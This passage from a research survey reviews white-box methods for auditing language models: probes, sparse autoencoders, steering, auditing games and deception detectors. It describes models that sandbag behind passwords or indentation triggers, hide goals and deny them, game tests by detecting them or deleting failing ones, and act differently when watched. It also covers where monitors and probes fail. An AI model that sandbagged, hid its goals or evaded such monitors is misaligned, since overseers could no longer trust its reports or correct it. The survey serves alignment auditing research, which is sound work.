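The developer could first test the agent in a simulation where it has the password, which would give much better evidence than more of the old transcripts. But the agent might well suspect a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests this may be unavoidable for many of the most serious risks, because they arise in high-stakes tasks that developers probably do not yet give to models. A model that knows this has good reason to think any such task is a test.

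## What reading a model's internals adds

A model's outputs may not reveal a goal if the model has never had a chance to act on it or recognises most tests. Investigators using white-box methods look for evidence in the model's activations and weights instead. A model computes activations for every token it reads or writes, so investigators can look for signs of a hidden behaviour even while the model is doing something harmless.

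### The main tools

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that works on activations. To build one, an investigator runs the model on texts already labelled "honest" or "dishonest", records the activations **x** at one layer, and finds numbers **w** and *b* for which

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

is close to 1 on the dishonest texts and close to 0 on the honest ones. For any new text, the probe then gives a score between 0 and 1. Probes cost very little to run, but a probe can only detect what its labelled examples taught it.

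An investigator can train an SAE without labels on the studied model's own activations, as on a reader model's, and look for features that become more active after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o to find out why training on bad advice makes a model broadly misaligned. They picked 1,000 of their SAE's 2.1 million features, choosing ones that had become more active on a set of test prompts. They interpreted the most important features by looking at the texts that activated them most. One feature responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature.

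*Steering* adds a chosen direction **d** to the activations while the model writes:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

The investigator chooses the direction and a strength, α, and the model produces altered text. When Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona direction to GPT-4o's activations, the model gave misaligned answers. Subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misaligned answers. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation that the feature contributes to the misbehaviour. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to reward hack, even though that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test.

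An investigator who has copies of a model from before and after fine-tuning can run both on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. The *logit lens* turns the difference into words by applying the step the model uses to convert its last activations into token scores.

Other tools describe activations in sentences. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations that it receives as input. A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation without being asked a question. These descriptions are easy to read, but both tools can miss the relevant information or mislead.

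### Two auditing games

In an *auditing game*, some researchers hide a behaviour in a model and others try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to please reward models, the networks that score answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only query the model. The game shows that greater access helped, but not how much of the benefit came from the internals. Reading the training data may have helped just as much, as it did in Lamerton and Roger's study of secret loyalties.

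Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set a harder problem. *Sandbagging* means hiding an ability during a test. A red team gave the auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging:

- Cedar imitated a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, on many kinds of task unless its prompt contained a password.
- Oak imitated the same weak model, but only on hacking exercises, and only when the description of its tools had the usual four-space indentation. Two-space indentation restored its full ability.

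The other three were benign, though the red team had given two of them odd habits to mislead the auditors. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple switched languages while reasoning. Yew was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing.

The auditors had 160 person-hours for the first phase and relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts to see whether a model's scores improved. They cleared Cedar and suspected the other four models, and were right about only one of the five. They were most suspicious of Yew, although they had an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which they knew was benign, for comparison. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts treated Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as a possible sign that the model was deliberately aiming for a middling score.

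Cedar was hard to catch because its mistakes looked like those of a real, weaker model. A capable model imitating a weak one can produce the same transcript as the weak model, so careful reading will not always tell them apart.

The auditors also had linear probes for deception, which gave Cedar clearly raised scores across many tasks, more consistently than any other model. After the game, Taylor and colleagues confirmed that Cedar's scores were higher when it was sandbagging than when it had the password, and that wrong answers alone did not explain the difference. But the auditors had not trusted the probes enough to act on them. They had some reason for doubt, since double negatives raised the scores of Baobab and Oak, and the probes failed to detect Oak's sandbagging.

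In the second phase, the auditors could fine-tune the models. They trained a model on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether its score on the whole test rose. Cedar's scores rose so much that the auditors raised their estimate of the chance it was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. But Baobab also gained ten percentage points on the science test, and the auditors continued to suspect it. In the end, they classified two of five models correctly. They ran out of time before training Yew or trying the method on Oak's hacking exercises, where it would have raised the score by about 35 points.

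Fine-tuning counts as white-box because it changes the weights, but a company can offer it as a service without showing anyone the weights. Taylor and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may work less well on a model that sandbags for its own reasons than on one that researchers have locked with a password. The game also had too few models and only one team of auditors, so it cannot provide reliable success rates for any method.

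### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a single theme changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 random pieces of web text and calculated the average difference at each of the first five tokens:

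$$\bar{\boldsymbol{\delta}}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{h}^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j}-\mathbf{h}^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here **h**<sub>i,j</sub> is the activation at token *j* of text *i*, and *N* is the number of texts. The researchers turned these differences into tokens and used them to steer the fine-tuned model.

One of their models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, from lists of numbers in which no reader could have found it. The tokens they recovered from its activations included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered a model that had learned false facts about baking, it answered an unrelated request for a joke with text about baking cakes.

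They then gave these results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to work out what 33 models had learned. The agent could ask each model up to five questions, and it identified the general subject for 91% of them. An agent that saw only ordinary answers identified the subject for 39%, even with up to 50 questions. When scored on details, the agent with activation results earned at least 4 points out of 5 on 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

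These models may have been unusually easy to read. Minder and colleagues suspect that when every training example shares a theme, the model learns to represent that theme all the time. In tests on three small models, they mixed the training examples with an equal amount of unrelated text, and the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2. The broad training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

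Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this more directly. They taught small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters, using seven training methods adjusted so that the quirk appeared about equally often. How well white-box tools found the quirk still varied greatly between methods. It was often hardest to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's original training data, the most realistic of the seven methods. It was also generally harder to find in models that had learned it by copying another model's answers. A white-box tool that finds a behaviour planted by narrow fine-tuning could therefore easily miss the same behaviour in a model that learned it during ordinary training.

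### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare many tools on many models. They made versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or writing code that detects the tests for an impossible problem and returns the expected answers.

The researchers made four models for each behaviour. They trained two on example conversations and two on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained all four not to confess to it. One version of this training taught the model to imitate answers that gave nothing away, and the other also penalised confessions.

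A Claude Haiku 4.5 agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Every set let it chat with the model and write the model's system prompt. At the end of each run, the agent made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with another model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with another model writing the inputs | 53.2% |
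| Prefilling, with another model writing the inputs | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, with the agent writing the inputs | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from the automated auditor Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

All but the last are black-box methods. *Text completion* gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. *User sampling* has the model write the user's next message, and *prefilling* supplies the first words of the model's answer. These tools worked much better when another model wrote varied inputs for them.

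The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers trained the target. The table compares the average success rate over five white-box tools with the rate for chat alone.

| Source of the hidden behaviour | Training against confession | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | 6.7 points higher |
| Conversations | Imitation only | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Penalties for confessing | 3.5 points lower |
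| Conversations | Penalties for confessing | 3.8 points lower |

Averaged over all four kinds of target, these gains and losses nearly cancel, partly because steering towards honesty lowers the average. The other four white-box tools average about 38% or 39%, slightly better than chat alone but far behind the three best black-box tools. On models that had learned from conversations and received penalties for confessing, no tool, black-box or white-box, beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

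White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever someone mentioned specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. With activation oracles it succeeded in 14, though text completion and prefilling with varied inputs each reached 15.

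Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped, but user sampling with varied inputs did, because the model generated messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. These messages contained the trigger, which is the hardest thing for an auditor to guess. They prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

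These successes don't show what an investigator could learn from a passive corpus. All the black-box tools in AuditBench involve choosing what to send the model, which someone with only saved transcripts cannot do, and the best of them send many unusual inputs. Many chat services also don't let outsiders write part of the model's answer or remove the chat format. A passive corpus would probably be enough to detect the most obvious behaviours, such as flattery, which the models displayed in ordinary answers.

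### Why evidence did not always help the agent

Some of the tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and suggest three reasons for it.

In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could have used text completion, it never did. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words the model would probably have written anyway.

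Misleading results also drew the agent away from better ideas. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these faults. In runs where it read Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri.

Even when the agent noticed useful evidence, it could fail to see what it meant. For the model that wrote code to recognise tests, the SAE returned features such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". An auditor who already suspected cheating might have connected these features to it at once, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. Many behaviours could explain the same feature, so the agent still had to think of the right one and find a prompt that would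 reveal it.

A better investigator might therefore get more out of the same tools. Haiku 4.5 was small even for a 2025 model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect careful preparation of a tool's output to matter less as agents improve.

### Monitoring activations during training

Measuring behaviour at every checkpoint takes many answers and a reliable judge. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tried to replace most of that work with activations. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they gave the original model instructions that either embodied or contradicted it, and took the difference between the average activations as the trait's direction, **d**<sub>t</sub>. At each checkpoint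 *k*, they measured how far the model's average activation on 115 neutral prompts had moved in that direction:

$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = \left(\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(k)}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{(0)}\right)\cdot\mathbf{d}_t$$

For example, suppose each activation has only two numbers and the harmlessness direction is (0.6, 0.8). If the average activation moves from (1, 2) to (0.5, 1), the change along that direction is −0.5 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = −1.1, a shift away from harmlessness.

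For each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the researchers trained a monitor, a statistical model that predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven changes. They tested the monitors on 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs on other datasets, counting a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitors missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised false alarms on 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%).

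The choice of traits mattered a great deal. The monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions.

Any fine-tuning moves a model's activations, so the monitor might only have been detecting that training had happened. To check this, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions about extreme sports, giving dangerous answers in one version and sensible answers to the same questions in the other. The sensible answers also moved the activations considerably, up to 72% as much as the dangerous ones in one model. By the end of training, though, the models trained on sensible answers gave misaligned responses at most 0.46% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for those trained on dangerous ones. The monitor distinguished the two versions well, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints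 and raising false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones. It must therefore have been responding to what the models were learning, not just to how much they had changed.

The monitor rarely gave advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it flagged four before the misaligned answers crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. Its main use is as a low-compute way for developers to decide when a full behavioural test is worth running.

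The monitor also transferred poorly to some new settings. When built from smaller models, it missed every dangerous checkpoint of a larger Qwen model, though training it on the larger model's own data reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. The miss rate was about 22% when researchers changed all of a model's weights instead of training a small addition to them. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. An outside auditor with only the final model could not use it, because it requires the original model and a set of earlier training runs with known results.

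### Detecting lies

Investigators would especially like to detect deception from internals, because a good liar's outputs may look honest. But to test a deception detector, they need examples they know are deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues that researchers do not yet have good examples of *strategic* deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

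A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, with no aim of misleading her. It would then be more like a stick insect, which deceives predators without intending to, than a poker player, who bluffs to make an opponent believe something false. A model told to play a dishonest character may likewise just be following instructions. A prompt may even change what the model treats as true, in which case a statement that contradicts its earlier answers isn't a lie.

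In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these problems by looking for *knowing falsehoods*, statements a model makes while believing them to be false. They collected 163,016 transcripts for training probes. In most, you can tell from the text alone whether the final answer is false. For example, a model might give a wrong answer, be asked whether it answered accurately, and reply "Yes". This makes labelling much easier, but a probe trained this way may miss deception that uses misleading but true statements, or no statements at all.

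They tested the probes on agents secretly instructed to carry out a second task as well as the user's. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and inserted "Yes" and "No" in turn as the agent's answer. The difference between the probe's scores for the two answers showed how much "No" looked like a lie. In one set of environments, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions. In another, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

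The advantage was larger when false alarms had to be rare. With the threshold set to flag 1% of innocent steps, the best probe for one large Qwen model outperformed a monitor running on the open-weight model Kimi K3 by 25 to 28 percentage points in the share of steps caught after the secret task had begun. The probe also cost far less to run. But the competing monitors could not read the agents' reasoning, which was METR's best source of evidence about the Hugging Face attack, so the comparison doesn't show that probes beat a monitor with a full transcript.

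Internals have a clearer advantage when the outputs are identical. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have. With the models' reasoning removed, a true denial and a false one could be word for word the same. Probes of the models' internals separated the two with AUCs between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, and did worse on the other three.

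One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, when they asked about renting computer chips, but behaved normally with customers on a free plan. The probe flagged 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, but only 2% of its denials to free customers. It also flagged 2% of honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model was playing a different character with free customers, one that "believes" it has no such goal. So even with full access to the internals, an auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would probably have missed the goal.

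The auditor also needs to know which goal to ask about. If an auditor asked a model about 100 possible goals, one of them real, a probe with the same accuracy would flag the real one 94% of the time, but it would also flag about two that the model doesn't have. Only about a third of the flagged goals would be real, but they would still make a very useful shortlist for further tests.

A simpler method did about as well on these eight models. It consisted of asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The method's median AUC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. This method needs token probabilities but no activations, so an auditor with grey-box access could use it.

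Probes can also learn the wrong concept. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes research in which linear probes confused lying with negation. This may be related to the false alarms that double negatives caused in the sandbagging game. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and concludes that they differ mainly in their training data, which can mix lying with other concepts. More numerous and varied examples should reduce this problem, and Hollinsworth and colleagues were still seeing improvements when they ran out of examples.

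### Is black-box access enough?

In 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for rigorous audits. They pointed out that auditors with white-box access can attack a model more effectively, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it. Several of the later experiments support their argument. Fine-tuning exposed Cedar after transcripts and prompts had failed to, and probes distinguished true denials from false ones that looked the same.

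Other results favour simpler methods. The most striking, besides AuditBench, comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who used their experiments with edited prompts to test activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and SAEs. They gave a Claude Opus 4.8 agent a transcript and asked whether a specific edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of the three tools than with the transcript alone. The result was the same with agents from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 had tried overnight to improve how the agent used the tools.

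The tools usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, only 0.6% of the autoencoder's outputs included an explicit statement that one caused the other. This limits what the tools add. The names "max" and "min" led to Gemma's mistake about random numbers, for example, but a tool that finds only the concepts of maximum and minimum in Gemma's activations adds little, because both words are already in the prompt.

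A planted behaviour may be easier to spot in a model's internals than a natural one. If a model is hiding a secret word, for example, that word may be active in its internals without appearing anywhere in the conversation. This may explain why the same tools did well in some auditing games but didn't help with natural behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the agent steer or otherwise alter the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment whose result the agent was meant to predict. They therefore didn't test whether such interventions would help.

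The value of access also depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) jointly varied how much of a model the auditor could see, how many queries they could make, and the size of their detection network. For estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger network helped more than greater access. Access mattered most for catching a developer who substituted false responses. For detecting lies by language models, most of the benefit of access came from seeing a single hidden layer, and further layers did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

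Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could sometimes trade one resource for another, such as many more queries in place of access to activations. The extra queries would help auditors find behaviours that varied prompts can reveal, as in AuditBench. They would help less with a model like Cedar, whose wrong answers were designed to look the same however many an auditor collected.

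After an incident, access to the weights may be more useful than any particular white-box tool. An investigator who has the weights can run a saved transcript through the model again, stop just before the important decision, read the activations there, and sample many continuations from that point. METR could not do this with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which had been deactivated.

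### Labels also depend on behaviour

Several goals can still fit the same evidence when researchers read a model's internals, because they have to interpret each feature or direction and check that interpretation against text. Wang and colleagues named the toxic persona feature after the passages that activated it, but those passages might also fit a label such as "fictional villains" or "hostile speech". To confirm that the feature affected misalignment, they steered the model with it and had another model grade the answers. Nghiem and colleagues likewise trained their monitor on GPT-4o's judgements of misaligned answers. Errors by an LLM judge can therefore affect white-box results as well as black-box ones.

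Steering shows that a feature can change a model's behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that feature. Turning up a feature for anger might make an agent delete files, even if anger had nothing to do with the files it deleted before. The evidence that anger contributed to those earlier deletions is stronger if the feature was active before them and suppressing it prevents them.

Even then, the feature may not identify a goal. Imagine that a coding agent has a feature labelled "making the tests pass", which becomes active just before the agent deletes a failing test. An agent that wanted correct code would also have to represent whether the tests pass, since it uses them to check its work. The investigator still needs a case in which wanting the tests to pass and wanting correct code would lead to different actions.

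Access to a model's internals allows some experiments that are difficult to run with prompts alone. An agent might write correct code only when it thinks someone is watching and delete tests otherwise, and it may not believe a prompt that says it is alone. If an investigator has found a direction that represents being watched, they can try suppressing it and count how often the agent deletes tests. Steering a model this way can also make it careless or incoherent, so the investigator should repeat the experiment with random directions at the same strength. If deletions increase only when the investigator suppresses the direction for being watched, the agent's good behaviour probably depended on thinking it was watched.
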